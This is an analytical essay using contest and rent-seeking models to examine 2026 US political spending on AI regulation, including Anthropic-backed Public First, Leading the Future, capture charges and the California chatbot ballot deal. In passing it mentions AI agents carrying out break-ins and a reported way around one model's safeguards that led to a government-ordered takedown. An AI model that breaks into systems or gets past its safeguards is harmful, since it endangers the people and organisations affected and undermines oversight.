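Public First Action seems to depend less on one source, but its other donors are secret. In April, Brad Carson told Axios that it had more than $50 million in cash. Anthropic had given $20 million by then, so at least $30 million had come from others. That money could have come from one billionaire or ten thousand small donors, which are very different cases in the free-riding models.

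Anthropic's employees also gave, although the company was already paying. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $3.15 million from six of them to the network's super PACs by October. Dario Amodei gave $1 million, the engineer Peter Lofgren gave $999,900, and one researcher gave $5,000. In Baik's model, all of them would have given nothing and let the company pay. But Anthropic had barred the use of its gifts in elections, so employees who wanted to help elect a candidate could not rely on the company's money and still had a reason to give.

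Direct gifts to candidates are spread more widely, as the rising-cost model predicts. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found 302 such gifts from Anthropic employees by the end of March, worth more than $880,000. Those who gave averaged more than $12,500 each, which implies about 70 donors at most. OpenAI employees had made 162 gifts worth over $300,000, and many of the largest donors seemed to work in safety-related areas.

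The legal limit explains why no single donor supplied all this money, but not why each person gave. A few thousand dollars almost never changes an election result, so someone who cared only about the result would keep the money. The same reasoning applies to the OpenAI staff who pledged money to Guardrails Alliance. A leader of that group told The Next Web (2026) that it wanted to be a "political home" for people who fear that the industry is buying elections. Its donors may value taking part, as most Americans who give to campaigns seem to. If so, their gifts should depend little on how much Anthropic or anyone else gives.

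## Do safety-motivated entrants change the outcome?

Donors who want AI to be safer can greatly shift the odds if nobody else on their side was going to spend much. Tullock's formula includes the donor's stake but not the motive, so a donor who would pay up to $200 million to get a safety law behaves like a company that would earn $200 million from it. The motive matters when the law changes, because the donor and the company may value the new version differently.

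### When a newcomer joins

Suppose two taxi firms compete for a licence worth 400 to each, at r = 1. Each spends 100, so they spend 200 together. If a third firm puts in one dollar, its chance of winning rises from zero to about 1 in 200. Its first dollar therefore returns

V / T

where V is the newcomer's stake and T is what the others already spend in total. The newcomer spends only if its stake exceeds that total. With a stake of 300, its first dollar returns $1.50, so it joins. With a stake of 150, it would get back 75 cents, so it stays out.

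Once the newcomer joins, all three firms adjust. Each stops where total spending, now including its own, equals V(1 − p), so its chance of winning is p = 1 − T/V. The three chances must add up to 1:

(1 − T/400) + (1 − T/400) + (1 − T/300) = 1

This gives T = 240. Each firm spends its own chance of winning times the total, which is 96, 96 and 48.

| Newcomer's stake | Newcomer spends | Each original firm spends | Total | Newcomer's chance |
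|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 0% |
| 300 | 48 | 96 | 240 | 20% |
| 400 | 89 | 89 | 267 | 33% |
| 1,200 | 245 | 49 | 343 | 71% |

The original firms never spend more in response to the newcomer, because each was already at the peak of its best-response curve and cuts back when rival spending rises. Total spending still rises, and when the newcomer's stake is 300, each original firm's expected profit falls from 100 to 64.

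Cornes and Hartley (2000) prove in *Rentseeking by Players with Constant Absolute Risk Aversion* that enough strong players in a contest drive out everyone else. For example, four firms with stakes of 400 would spend a total of 300, so a newcomer with a stake of 300 would only break even on its first dollar and would not join.

Cheap influence can make up for a small stake. In *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*, Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026) solve the contest for players who pay different prices for the same effort, and find that entry depends on the stake divided by the price. If the newcomer with a stake of 150 could buy influence at half price, it would behave like one with a stake of 300 and buy 48 units at a cost of 24.

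In February 2026, Public First's Democratic arm entered the New York primary by spending $450,000 to support Alex Bores, after Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking him, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). At r = 1, that is the best response of a group with a stake of about $2.2 million. The two networks' final spending implied a stake of about $66 million, so the $450,000 was probably only the group's first round of spending.

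### A donor on the public's side

A fight over a safety rule has two sides rather than three separate players, and in the simplest model, only the member of each side with the highest stake spends money. Suppose a rule would cost an AI company 400. Millions of people would each gain a little from it, but the most motivated group among them has a stake of only 20. Now suppose a donor with a stake of 200 joins the public's side.

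| | Public alone | With the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Public's side spends | 0.9 | 44 |
| Company spends | 18 | 89 |
| Total | 19 | 133 |
| Chance that the rule passes | 5% | 33% |
| Company's expected profit | 363 | 178 |

The donor makes the rule seven times as likely to win, though its stake is only half the company's. It will give if it values the rule at more than 20, the stake of the group that would otherwise pay. That threshold is much lower than the total of 200 that kept a weak newcomer out of the licence contest. The same newcomer, with a stake of 150, would give here and raise the rule's chance to 27%.

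The donor's arrival also makes the company spend five times as much, because a favourite spends more against a stronger challenger. The company's spending peaks at 100, when the two stakes are equal. Against a donor with a stake of 1,200, the company would cut its spending to 75, and the rule would have a three-in-four chance of passing.

AI donors followed this pattern only partly. After Anthropic's gift in February 2026, the light-touch camp's donors gave almost nothing beyond what they had already promised, whereas the pattern predicts that they would give more. The pattern fits better if the contest began earlier. The head of one technology trade group believes that Leading the Future was founded in response to Anthropic's support for state AI bills. If so, its founding was the favourite's reply.

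A safety donor can have a large stake in a law that would only slightly reduce risk. Someone who would give $10 billion to prevent a catastrophe, and thinks a law would cut its probability by 0.1 percentage points, has a stake of $10 million in that law. Nobody can measure that reduction in probability, and a small change in the estimate greatly changes how much the donor should spend.

### When it matters who else wins

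In Tullock's contest, a player that loses doesn't care who beat it. Linster (1993), in *A Generalized Model of Rent-Seeking Behavior*, gave each player a value for each possible winner. Its special cases include Tullock's contest, in which a player gets nothing unless it wins, and a camp whose members all share the prize.

With such lists, a player at r = 1 stops spending where

T = (value of its own win) − (average value of the outcome, weighted by each player's chance)

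Fear of a rival winning changes who enters. Suppose the earlier newcomer, with a stake of 150, would also lose 150 if either taxi firm got the licence. Winning is now worth 300 more to it than losing, so it joins and spends 48. If it feared only one of the two firms, and both were equally likely to win, its first dollar would return (150 + 75) / 200, or about $1.13, and it would still join. So a safety-motivated donor may enter a contest in which winning earns it nothing, because it fears what one particular rival would do with the prize.

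*Extremism Drives Out Moderation* (Klose and Kovenock, 2012) compares two versions of a contest between three players whose preferred outcomes lie on a line. Suppose one player wants lax AI rules, one wants moderate rules and one wants strict rules. Each values its own outcome at 100, a neighbouring outcome at 50 and the opposite extreme at 25.

| | Raffle (r = 1) | Highest spender always wins |
|---|---|---|
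| Each extreme player spends | 16 | 37.5 on average |
| Moderate player spends | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 75 on average |
| Chance of moderate rules | 20% | 0% |

Moderate rules would be worth 200 to the three players together, compared with 175 for either extreme. But the moderate player finds either extreme tolerable, so it has less reason to spend. When the highest spender always wins, the moderate player stays out, and adding more moderate players does not help. *The all-pay auction with complete information and identity-dependent externalities* (Klose and Kovenock, 2013) shows that the usual result, with only two active players, still holds when players care slightly about who else wins. When they care more, identical players can end up with different profits.

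Allies also free-ride when each values the other's win. If three players care only about their own win, worth 100, each spends 22 in a raffle and has a one-in-three chance of winning. If two of them also value each other's win at 50, those two cut their spending to 16 each, and the third wins 43% of the time. Two safety donors who prefer slightly different laws could weaken their own side in this way.

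The two AI camps' policy aims overlap, so their contest is less polarised than the three-position model predicts. The highest spender is far from certain to win an election or a legislative fight, so some money should still go to the middle position.

### Environmental groups against richer industries

Environmental groups faced a similar mismatch. They spent several million dollars a year on lobbying, while polluting industries paid billions a year to comply with the resulting laws. Even so, Congress passed 21 major environmental laws in the 1970s, three times as many as in the 1960s. *Environmental Protection and Free Trade* (Yu, 1999) explains this with a model in which groups can try to influence public opinion as well as lobby.

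The model has three stages. First, environmentalists and industrialists spend money to change what the public wants. Next, each group offers the government contributions that depend on the policy it chooses. Finally, the government sets a pollution limit, weighing contributions against the support it loses by departing from the median voter's preference. If the groups could only offer contributions, environmentalists who could not afford large enough ones would have no influence, but they always have some when they can also persuade the public. Persuasion also lowers the contribution they need to make for any given policy, because the government already has a reason to move their way.

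Raising voters' attention to an issue works differently from persuading them. Suppose the industry gains a fixed amount, a, from each step towards laxer rules, and w is the weight the government gives to voters. With Yu's squared cost of straying from voters, and no contributions from environmentalists, the policy is lax by

(gap between policy and what the median voter wants) = a / w

Persuasion moves the point from which the gap is measured. Attention raises w, and doubling w halves the gap even if nobody changes their mind. Polls already show that most Americans want more AI regulation, so there is little need to persuade them.

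Yu's result weakens when a product's price is set on world markets. Persuasion is then worth less, and the groups compete harder through contributions.

In another model, a company can reduce opposition by taking less profit. *How to Win the Political Contest* (Graichen, Requate and Dijkstra, 2001) studies Schönau, a small German town where environmentalists beat the regional energy monopolist and founded their own supply company. In the model, the environmentalists' chance of winning depends on the monopolist's rent and on the social costs that people attribute to its energy. The monopolist does best to produce less than it would if unchallenged. An AI company might likewise adopt safety measures voluntarily to reduce opposition.

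Some polluters lobby for strict rules. DuPont, the largest maker of ozone-depleting chemicals, fought regulation for decades but called for a complete phase-out in March 1988. It had already invested in substitutes, and its European rivals had not kept up. Grey (2017), in *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection*, models a company that invests in a clean technology and then lobbies for a pollution tax that takes customers from its rival. The company pushes the tax above the level that is best for society, but society still gains whenever the lobbying causes the switch to clean production. Environmental protection can therefore happen without any group that cares about the environment.

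### Eth's case for Public First

Within days of Public First's launch, Daniel Eth, who writes about AI policy, argued in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that the network would gain more from each dollar than Leading the Future. He had earlier expected the AI industry to dominate Congress as crypto had, but now thought the two groups together might strengthen supporters of regulation. He gave six reasons.

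Political money has falling returns, so the smaller budget should buy more per dollar. The first advertisements in a primary make a candidate's name known, and later ones have to persuade voters who already know the candidate. Leading the Future's unspent $20 million supports this. But Public First gave up a good part of its advantage by putting more than half of its candidate spending into the Bores race, where its last million dollars probably bought much less than its first.

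Eth also expected voters and politicians to favour regulation, and polls showed that voters did. Leading the Future's support became a liability in some races, as Eth had predicted, though Micah Lasher rejected both camps in his victory speech in New York.

Politicians' sympathies are harder to judge. After winning the primary, Lasher endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, as Hashim and Irwin report, and Leading the Future began talking about strong guardrails. But no federal safety law had passed by early December 2026, and politicians may have been following voters rather than their own convictions.

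Eth also argued that Leading the Future would spread itself thin by fighting for data centres and energy projects too. It did add a data-centre super PAC, Building the Future, which spent $400,000 on Darline Graham's losing Senate campaign in South Carolina, but the camp still had $20 million left over. The data-centre fight probably hurt its reputation more than its finances, because it tied the group to something voters were rejecting in local ballots.

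Eth thought that Public First's existence would surprise politicians more than Leading the Future's, since everyone already knew that AI companies were rich. Eth predicted that if Public First spent even half as much as its rival, politicians would be struck by how close it had come. It spent about three-quarters as much on candidates. In October it also gave $3 million, on top of earlier gifts, to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, the California legislator who wrote the vetoed safety bill SB 1047. Nobody has measured how this spending changed politicians' expectations, and the election results don't show that Public First achieved more per dollar than its rival.

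### Spending that backfires

Eth's remaining reason was salience, meaning how much voters think about an issue when they vote. He argued that spending by either camp would make AI more salient and so push politicians towards what voters want. If so, the light-touch camp's spending partly works against its own aims.

A small change to Tullock's formula captures this. Suppose every dollar that either camp spends draws attention worth s dollars of influence to the guardrails camp. If the light-touch camp spends x and the guardrails camp spends y, the light-touch camp's chance is

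p = x / ((1 + s)(x + y))

Eth considered a hypothetical contest in which the light-touch camp has $100 million and its opponents have $50 million. With no salience effect, the light-touch camp would win two-thirds of the time. If each dollar drew 33 cents of attention, the odds would be even. At the amounts the networks actually spent on candidates, $36.0 million and $26.8 million, 15 cents would make the odds even.

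The formula also implies that both camps should spend less, because salience has the same effect on their budgets as dividing both stakes by 1 + s. Two camps with stakes of 300 would each spend 75 without salience. With s at 33 cents, each spends about 56, and the light-touch camp's chance of winning falls from 50% to 37.5%. Eth suggested that safety donors might match their rivals dollar for dollar and beat them on effectiveness. In this model, matching would waste money, since the more attention helps safety donors, the less they need to spend.

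Spending more still never lowers a camp's own chance in this formula. It can do so once each side has some influence before the spending starts, as in the background-influence model. An attack then backfires when

s > (influence the target already has) / (influence already against the target)

Suppose a candidate has a 10% chance of winning, with 10 units of influence for him and 90 against. Each dollar spent against him backfires if it draws more than 11 cents' worth of useful attention to him. In an even race, it would have to draw more than a dollar's worth. Attacks on long-shot candidates backfire most easily because the attacker has much less left to gain than the target.

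Bores, who was far behind when the attacks began, looked like such a candidate. In *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, Piper (2026) argues that the crypto industry's methods work only on issues that few voters follow, and that Leading the Future had bet on its own product being unimportant. The article came out the day before the primary, which Bores lost. An attack can raise a candidate's chances without getting him elected, and other politicians may still credit the attack with his defeat.

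Leading the Future also abandoned Fairshake's practice of not mentioning its own industry in its ads. Its early attack on Bores was about AI law, which gave news outlets a story about AI companies trying to stop a regulator.

Neither camp's money was the main cause of the attention, though. Eth's mechanism probably worked in one district, but data-centre disputes and the summer's break-ins by AI agents drew most of the attention elsewhere.

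When Anthropic announced its second gift to Public First Action, it described the gift as one way to "raise the salience of this urgent policy debate". A company that expects voters to take its side has good reason to spend money on drawing attention to the issue rather than on candidates.

### Two readings of Anthropic's money

Anthropic presents its gifts as a response to danger. In its February announcement (Anthropic 2026), it argued that the policies it supports are not for its own benefit because they mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also denied trying to hold back smaller developers, saying it wants transparency rules to cover only companies that build the most powerful models.

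Its critics call this regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

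Most people on either side of this argument have something to gain from it. Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", but Fortune (2025) notes that his venture capital firm had invested in it. Sacks, also a venture capitalist, repeated the charge in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had talked of Anthropic one day being the only private company in the world. Fortune (2026) reports that Baker heard this second-hand and that Amodei responded publicly. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Don’t let government pick winners and losers on AI* (2026) claims that Anthropic wants rules to "protect their incumbent position and enhance their bottom line".

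Both readings can be true. The economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" comes from laws that banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the shops were shut. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that such alliances need not be cynical. Anthropic, like DuPont, may be both bootlegger and Baptist.

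*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture as policy that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so it covers a company that sincerely campaigns for a bad law and gets it, but not one that wins a good law for selfish reasons. The same test applies to Leading the Future's donors, whether they want light rules to protect their investments or because they believe strict rules would slow a useful technology.

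Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024. Most worried that the industry would get rules that were too weak, or none, rather than rules that shut out newcomers. Most did not think AI companies had captured US policy yet. Wei and colleagues add that some accusations of capture seem to serve the accuser's own interests. Their examples include Andreessen Horowitz, which later became the largest funder of Leading the Future.

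### Where the two readings part

A company's stake in a safety rule has three parts:

V = (business won from rivals) − (own cost of complying) + (value it puts on the harm avoided)

If Anthropic only wants to burden its rivals, the last term is zero. In the earlier example of two developers and a law on independent safety tests, the law brings the first developer 5 at no extra cost, so that developer supports it on either reading. A stricter law that lets the government delay dangerous models might cost the first developer 12 and bring it 4. If the developer cares only about profit, its stake is −8 and it will pay to defeat the law. If it also values the avoided harm at 20, its stake is 12 and it will pay to pass the law.

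| Situation | A company that wants to burden rivals | A company that wants safer AI |
|---|---|---|
| A rule would cost it more than it wins from rivals | Opposes the rule | Supports it if the harm avoided is large enough |
| Rivals adopt its safety practices voluntarily | Loses interest, since the rule no longer costs them more | Still wants the rule if rivals might drop those practices |
| Lawmakers choose which developers to cover | Wants to include rivals that would struggle to comply | Wants to include whoever builds dangerous models |
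| Lawmakers offer it an exemption | Accepts | Declines if its own models are dangerous |
| Another donor offers to pay for the campaign | Cuts its own spending | Also cuts its own spending |

The bottom row does not distinguish between the two readings, because both kinds of company can free-ride. Anthropic gave to Public First Action again in July, although other donors had by then given the group far more than Anthropic had. Anthropic may have thought the group still needed money for work outside elections, which was all its gifts could fund, or it may have wanted the credit.

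We can infer less from which companies the rules cover than Anthropic's statement suggests. Rules limited to the most powerful models spare start-ups, which weakens Sacks's version of the charge, but they still apply to OpenAI, Google and Meta, the rivals that matter most to Anthropic's sales. A company with costly safety practices would want those competitors to pay for them too.

Anthropic's July proposals are better evidence of concern about safety. The company asked for independent evaluation, civil penalties and a way for governments to slow or block models that could cause catastrophic harm. A power to block the most capable models threatens the few companies that build them, including Anthropic. A cynical company might still ask for such a power if it expected to pass the tests and its rivals to fail, or if it expected Congress to refuse.

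In June 2026 officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two of its models, Fable and Mythos, after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Export controls then led Anthropic to take them offline entirely, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Six weeks later Anthropic asked for stronger government powers. A simple wish to burden rivals does not easily explain that request, but a company that had just been through an emergency shutdown might also prefer fixed rules to improvised ones for ordinary business reasons.

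The next Congress could provide a cleaner test of Anthropic's motives. In a letter, John Hickenlooper raised the possibility of a ban on self-improving AI, which would hurt the leading developers most. If Anthropic supported a binding version that restricted its own research at least as much as its rivals', profit alone would not explain its position well. If it fought for an exemption, the charge of regulatory capture would look much stronger.

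## Is the spending wasted, and what could limit it?

A fight over AI rules uses up resources, may end in a worse policy, and transfers money between people. The first two make society as a whole poorer, as the lobbyists' time and the lost rides did in the taxi example. The transfers only change who has the money, as the higher fares did.

Contest models usually count every dollar spent as used up, which overstates the waste. Che and Gale, in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998), also consider the case where a politician gets some value from the spending. If $100 of advertising is worth $70 to the candidate it supports, then $70 is a transfer and $30 is waste. But transfers can also cause waste, because, as Hillman and Long note, people spend money to get jobs that let them collect bribes.

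### Little spending, large loss

In the earlier example, a law on independent safety tests brings the public 50 and the first AI developer 5 but costs the second developer 15, so society is better off by 40. At r = 1, the two developers together spend 3.75 on lobbying, and the second developer defeats the law 75% of the time. The expected loss to society from not having the law is therefore 30 (75% of 40), eight times what the developers spend.

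The public has the most to gain but spends nothing, because each person's share of the benefit is tiny. Suppose instead that the public and the first developer acted as one player with a stake of 55.

| | First developer alone supports the law | Public and first developer act as one |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 3.75 | 11.8 |
| Chance that the law fails | 75% | 21% |
| Expected loss from a worse policy | 30 | 8.6 |
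| Spending and policy loss together | 33.75 | 20.4 |

Spending triples, but the combined loss falls by about 40%. Gary Becker argued in the 1980s that competition between pressure groups tends to produce efficient policies, because people who lose from a wasteful policy lose more than its supporters gain and so press harder. Hillman and Long point out that Becker assumed every group had solved its free-riding problem, which the public has not done in the first column.

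Tullock thought that democracies also push politicians towards wasteful favours, because voters punish favours that are obvious. A city could not pay bus drivers to do nothing, but it can pay them to drive nearly empty buses. Favours to AI companies are also hard for voters to see. Neither preemption nor a safety rule that happens to burden a company's rivals costs the Treasury anything.

The loss can also come from technology that nobody develops. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that the first companies in a market also gain political power first and can lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach. To keep the leaders from using regulation against them, later companies copy that approach instead of trying a better one, which Callander calls a pure inefficiency. Either a safety standard or a federal standard that an industry wrote to keep rules light could have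 this effect.

### When one outcome prevents serious harm

Extra spending in favour of a law benefits society if

(rise in the law's chance of passing) × (the law's value to society) > rise in everyone's total spending

Suppose a safety donor with a stake of 15 replaces the first developer as the supporter of the testing law. Each side then spends 3.75, so total spending rises by 3.75, and the law's chance of passing rises from 25% to 50%. If the law is worth 40 to society, the expected gain is 10, which exceeds the added spending, so the donor's entry helps society. If the tests prevented a harm of only 2, the law would leave society worse off by 8. The donor's entry would then cause an expected loss of 2 plus the 3.75 in added spending, or 5.75 in total. Both sides would spend the same amounts in either case, so an observer couldn't tell from their budgets whether the donor's entry helped.

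When the harm is very large, the amount spent matters far less than which way it moves policy. Suppose a law would cut the probability of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion by 0.1 percentage points, which makes the law worth $10 billion. The $62.8 million that the two AI networks spent on candidates would pay for itself if it raised the law's chance of passing by about 0.6 percentage points. But the two networks mostly supported opposite policies, so their combined effect could easily have been zero or negative. Leading the Future's donors could make the same calculation about medical discoveries that strict rules might delay. The two camps disagree mostly about the law's value, which contest theory takes as given.

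### Lobbying that carries information

Lobbying isn't pure waste if lawmakers learn from it. In 2026 OpenAI helped shape Adam's Law, a California law on children and chatbots. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that the company described its role as explaining to lawmakers how its models work. OpenAI told them that a chatbot has no endless scroll and that, according to its data, most teenagers use the technology for specific projects. Lawmakers could not easily have got that data elsewhere, but OpenAI had a reason to choose facts that made chatbots look safer than social media.

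Opponents can correct a selective account, and Callander hopes that a politically divided AI industry would reveal more through its lobbying. But Callander also cites earlier work with Li, which found that companies hoping to profit from AI are reluctant to share what they know about its harms, and more so when the market is more competitive. Rival companies will probably expose each other's weak safety practices more readily than a danger that all their products share.

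### Limiting what each player can spend

Che and Gale showed that a cap on spending can increase the total if the highest spender always wins. Suppose a licence is worth 400 to one taxi firm and 100 to another. Without a cap, the first firm spends 50 on average, and the second, which usually spends nothing, averages 12.5. If the town limits each firm to 40, the first firm can't outspend the second if the second spends the full 40. Both therefore spend 40 for an even chance of winning, and the total rises from 62.5 to 80. In this example, a cap reduces the average total only if it is below 31.25, and a cap above 50 leaves it unchanged.

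Similarly, a politician who wants to collect as much as possible may do best to exclude the bidder who values the prize most, as Michael Baye, Dan Kovenock and Casper de Vries showed in 1993. Suppose a third firm values the licence at 90. It spends nothing while the firm that values the licence at 400 competes. If the town bars that firm, the other two are closely matched and spend a total of 85.5 on average.

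Neither result holds if the contest works like a raffle, where the favourite spends more than the underdog but cannot deter it from competing. Limiting the favourite therefore removes more spending than it encourages.

| Rule | Average total if the highest spender always wins | Total in a raffle (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes of 400 and 100, no cap | 62.5 | 80 |
| The same, with a cap of 40 | 80 | 63 |
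| The same, with a cap of 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Stakes of 400, 100 and 90, no cap | 62.5 | 85 |
| The same, without the 400 firm | 85.5 | 47 |

A spending cap is therefore more likely to backfire when a few officials choose a winner, as with a government contract, than in a long fight over a federal statute.

A cap also changes who wins. In the highest-spender contest, a cap of 40 cuts the favourite's chance from 87.5% to 50%. Society loses from this if the favourite values the licence more because it would run a better service. But Che and Gale note that a scattered group such as consumers may look like a weak bidder only because its members free-ride. In the earlier example, a safety rule would cost an AI company 400, and the keenest group among the public had a stake of 20. If the highest spender always wins, the rule passes 2.5% of the time without a cap and half the time with a cap of 9,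 though the cap raises total spending from 10.5 to 18. In a raffle, the same cap raises the rule's chance from 5% to 33% and cuts total spending.

### Ways round a cap

In *Caps on Political Lobbying*, a comment on Che and Gale's article, Kaplan and Wettstein argue that few caps are absolute. After the 1999 Israeli elections, for example, the winning candidate's party was fined $3.2 million for breaking campaign finance rules, but the candidate stayed in office. Donors can also switch to a less effective way of spending.

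If the taxi firms may exceed the cap of 40 but must pay two dollars for each extra dollar of influence, the underdog still won't pay more than 100 in all, and the favourite still only needs to outbid it. Each firm's average cost and chance of winning are therefore the same as without a cap. Together the firms still pay 62.5 on average, but the influence they buy falls by 18%, from 62.5 to 51.25.

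Both models assume a politician with no view of the policy. Pastine and Pastine (2006), in *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying*, drop that assumption and find that a cap always helps the lobbyist whose position the politician already prefers. In their model, tightening a cap that already restricts spending always reduces total spending. But when donors can exceed a cap by paying a fine, Pastine finds that a tighter cap can again raise total contributions. If the fine is too small to stop all giving, money has the least influence on policy under a cap that is low but not zero.

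### What US law allows

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld limits on contributions to candidates but struck down limits on what campaigns and independent groups may spend. *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) also allowed corporations and unions to spend independently without limit. A federal appeals court then ruled in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that groups that only spend independently may accept contributions of any size, which led to super PACs. Companies still may not give their own funds to federal candidates, but they may spend as much as they like on lobbying.

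American law therefore resembles Kaplan and Wettstein's model. It caps gifts to candidates but leaves a more expensive way around the cap, through super PACs. In the weeks before an election, for example, candidates can buy broadcast time at a station's lowest rate, but super PACs can't. The model predicts that the existing limits make influence more expensive without changing total costs or who wins.

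Congress could not cap super PAC spending unless the Supreme Court reversed its position or the states ratified a constitutional amendment. The Campaign Legal Center wants to overturn the legal framework. Its more modest proposals are better disclosure and stricter enforcement of the rule that super PACs must act independently of candidates. These could survive in court, since the justices upheld disclosure rules in *Citizens United* itself.

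### What disclosure could change

OpenAI's work on children's safety shows that voters and activists can miss who is funding a campaign. In 2026 the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child safety organisations to endorse its policy priorities. OpenAI had pledged $10 million to the coalition and was its only funder as of April, but some of the organisations did not know of OpenAI's involvement. At least two withdrew when they found out. One nonprofit leader, quoted in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, called it "a very grimy feeling". Earlier disclosure might have prevented those endorsements without reducing anyone's budget.

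Disclosure has a less certain effect on total spending. If advocacy nonprofits had to name their donors, each camp could better estimate how much the other would pay to win. A favourite would spend more if it learned that its opponent's stake was larger than it had thought, and less if the stake was smaller. Named donors may also face retaliation from officials, which is a greater worry for a company already in conflict with the White House than for one on good terms with it.

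If lobbying reports also had to state which side a company took on each bill and how much it spent on that bill, researchers could measure matching directly. Voters could see when a company publicly supports a safety law while privately paying lobbyists to weaken it.

### Moving the decision

Another remedy is to make money matter less to the decision. Callander suggests giving an independent agency authority over AI before the industry becomes too powerful. Once a statute creates the agency, companies need 60 votes in the Senate to change its powers.

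In Tullock's model, moving decisions about AI from Congress to an agency reduces spending if it lowers r, which measures how strongly spending affects the chance of winning. With two equal camps and r at or below 1, halving r halves total spending. But an agency has fewer people to persuade than Congress, which could make influence easier to buy, and Callander acknowledges that the industry might capture it. Callander therefore suggests creating an agency dedicated to AI, or clearly choosing an existing one early, because companies otherwise look for the friendliest regulator.

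Callander also suggests shaping the industry so that money, jobs and public sympathy do not all build up in the same companies. This might reduce companies' political power without limiting how large any of them becomes in its market. But regulators would have to predict which companies will become powerful, and those companies would lobby against the separation.

### Asking for less

A player can also reduce its opponent's reason to spend by proposing a milder policy than it wants. Gil Epstein and Shmuel Nitzan called this strategic restraint in 2004. In their account, rivals first choose which policies to propose and then compete over them, and each may gain from restraint.

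Suppose the strictness of an AI law runs from 0 to 3. The industry wants 0 and its opponents want 3. Each side loses 100 times the square of the distance between the final law and the law it wants, so if the law lands at 1, the industry loses 100 and its opponents lose 400. As in a raffle, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total campaign spending. The last two columns include the loss from the law and the campaign spending.

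| Industry's proposal | Opponents' proposal | Total spending | Industry's expected cost | Opponents' expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 450 | 675 | 675 |
| 1 | 3 | 267 | 544 | 356 |
| 1 | 2 | 150 | 325 | 325 |

When the industry raises its proposal from 0 to 1, its stake in winning falls only from 900 to 800, but its opponents' stake falls from 900 to 400. The industry becomes the favourite and spends less. The opponents' best response is to propose 2. With proposals of 1 and 2, neither side can gain by changing its own.

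This depends on a side's losses growing faster than the policy's distance from its ideal. If a side lost a flat 300 for each step away from its ideal, a milder proposal would reduce both stakes equally. The industry would give up ground without improving its odds, and moving its proposal from 0 to 1 would raise its expected cost from 675 to 750. The other side must also believe the mild proposal is sincere, so a company that asks for a modest law and then lobbies to weaken it does not reduce its opponents' stake.

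Leading the Future's milder language after the New York primary could be strategic restraint or a response to polls. A bill that the group wrote itself, with duties its donors had previously opposed, would be a better sign of restraint.

### Settling instead

Rivals can both gain by agreeing not to spend money fighting. If two firms each value a licence at 100 and compete for it in a raffle, each spends 25 and expects a profit of 25. If they share the licence equally instead, each gets 50. In the AI law example, if the two sides settled on a strictness of 1.5, each would lose 225, less than in any contest in the table.

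Overconfidence can prevent a settlement. If each taxi firm expects to spend 25 and believes it will win 80% of the time, it expects a profit of 55 from fighting and will refuse a settlement worth 50. A settlement also needs a way to hold both sides to it, and it can exclude people it affects.

The clearest AI case began in October 2025, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on children and chatbots that the advocacy group Common Sense Media had co-sponsored. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure with similar provisions, and in December OpenAI proposed its own, which mostly repeated existing law. Each measure provided that only the one with more yes votes would take effect (CalMatters, 2026), so the two sides were heading for a contest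 with a single winner.

On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their ballot measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the act would have required chatbot companies to estimate users' ages, undergo independent safety audits and give parents controls. It would also have banned advertising aimed at children and the simulation of romantic relationships with them. Common Sense Media gave up two proposals from its original measure, a ban on smartphones in schools and a rule barring minors from chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reports that the merged measure also dropped families' right to sue and left enforcement to the state attorney general.

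James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, told Axios that passing a similar law in the legislature would "save us a lot of money" on a ballot campaign. Nobody knows how much the two would have spent against each other, but California's ballot fights over Uber and Lyft drivers in 2020 and sports betting in 2022 each cost more than $200 million.

The deal did not settle the issue because other advocates had not agreed to it. In March a coalition of child safety and civil society groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, objected that the measure limited families' ability to sue and let the companies responsible for harm write their own rules. Critics also worried that the measure would lock in weak rules. According to LAist, changing it after voters approved it would have taken a two-thirds vote of the legislature. Common Sense Media and OpenAI put the measure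 on hold and took their proposals to the legislature.

Lawmakers passed Adam's Law at the end of August by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, and Newsom signed it on 10 September. It kept the age checks, audits and limits on advertising, and added usage limits for minors that only a parent can change. It also restored part of what the January deal had dropped. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* lists a private right of redress for families when a company breaks the rules on crisis referrals, parental notice, default protections or harmful outputs. Lawmakers narrowed some of the liability provisions in the days before the vote.

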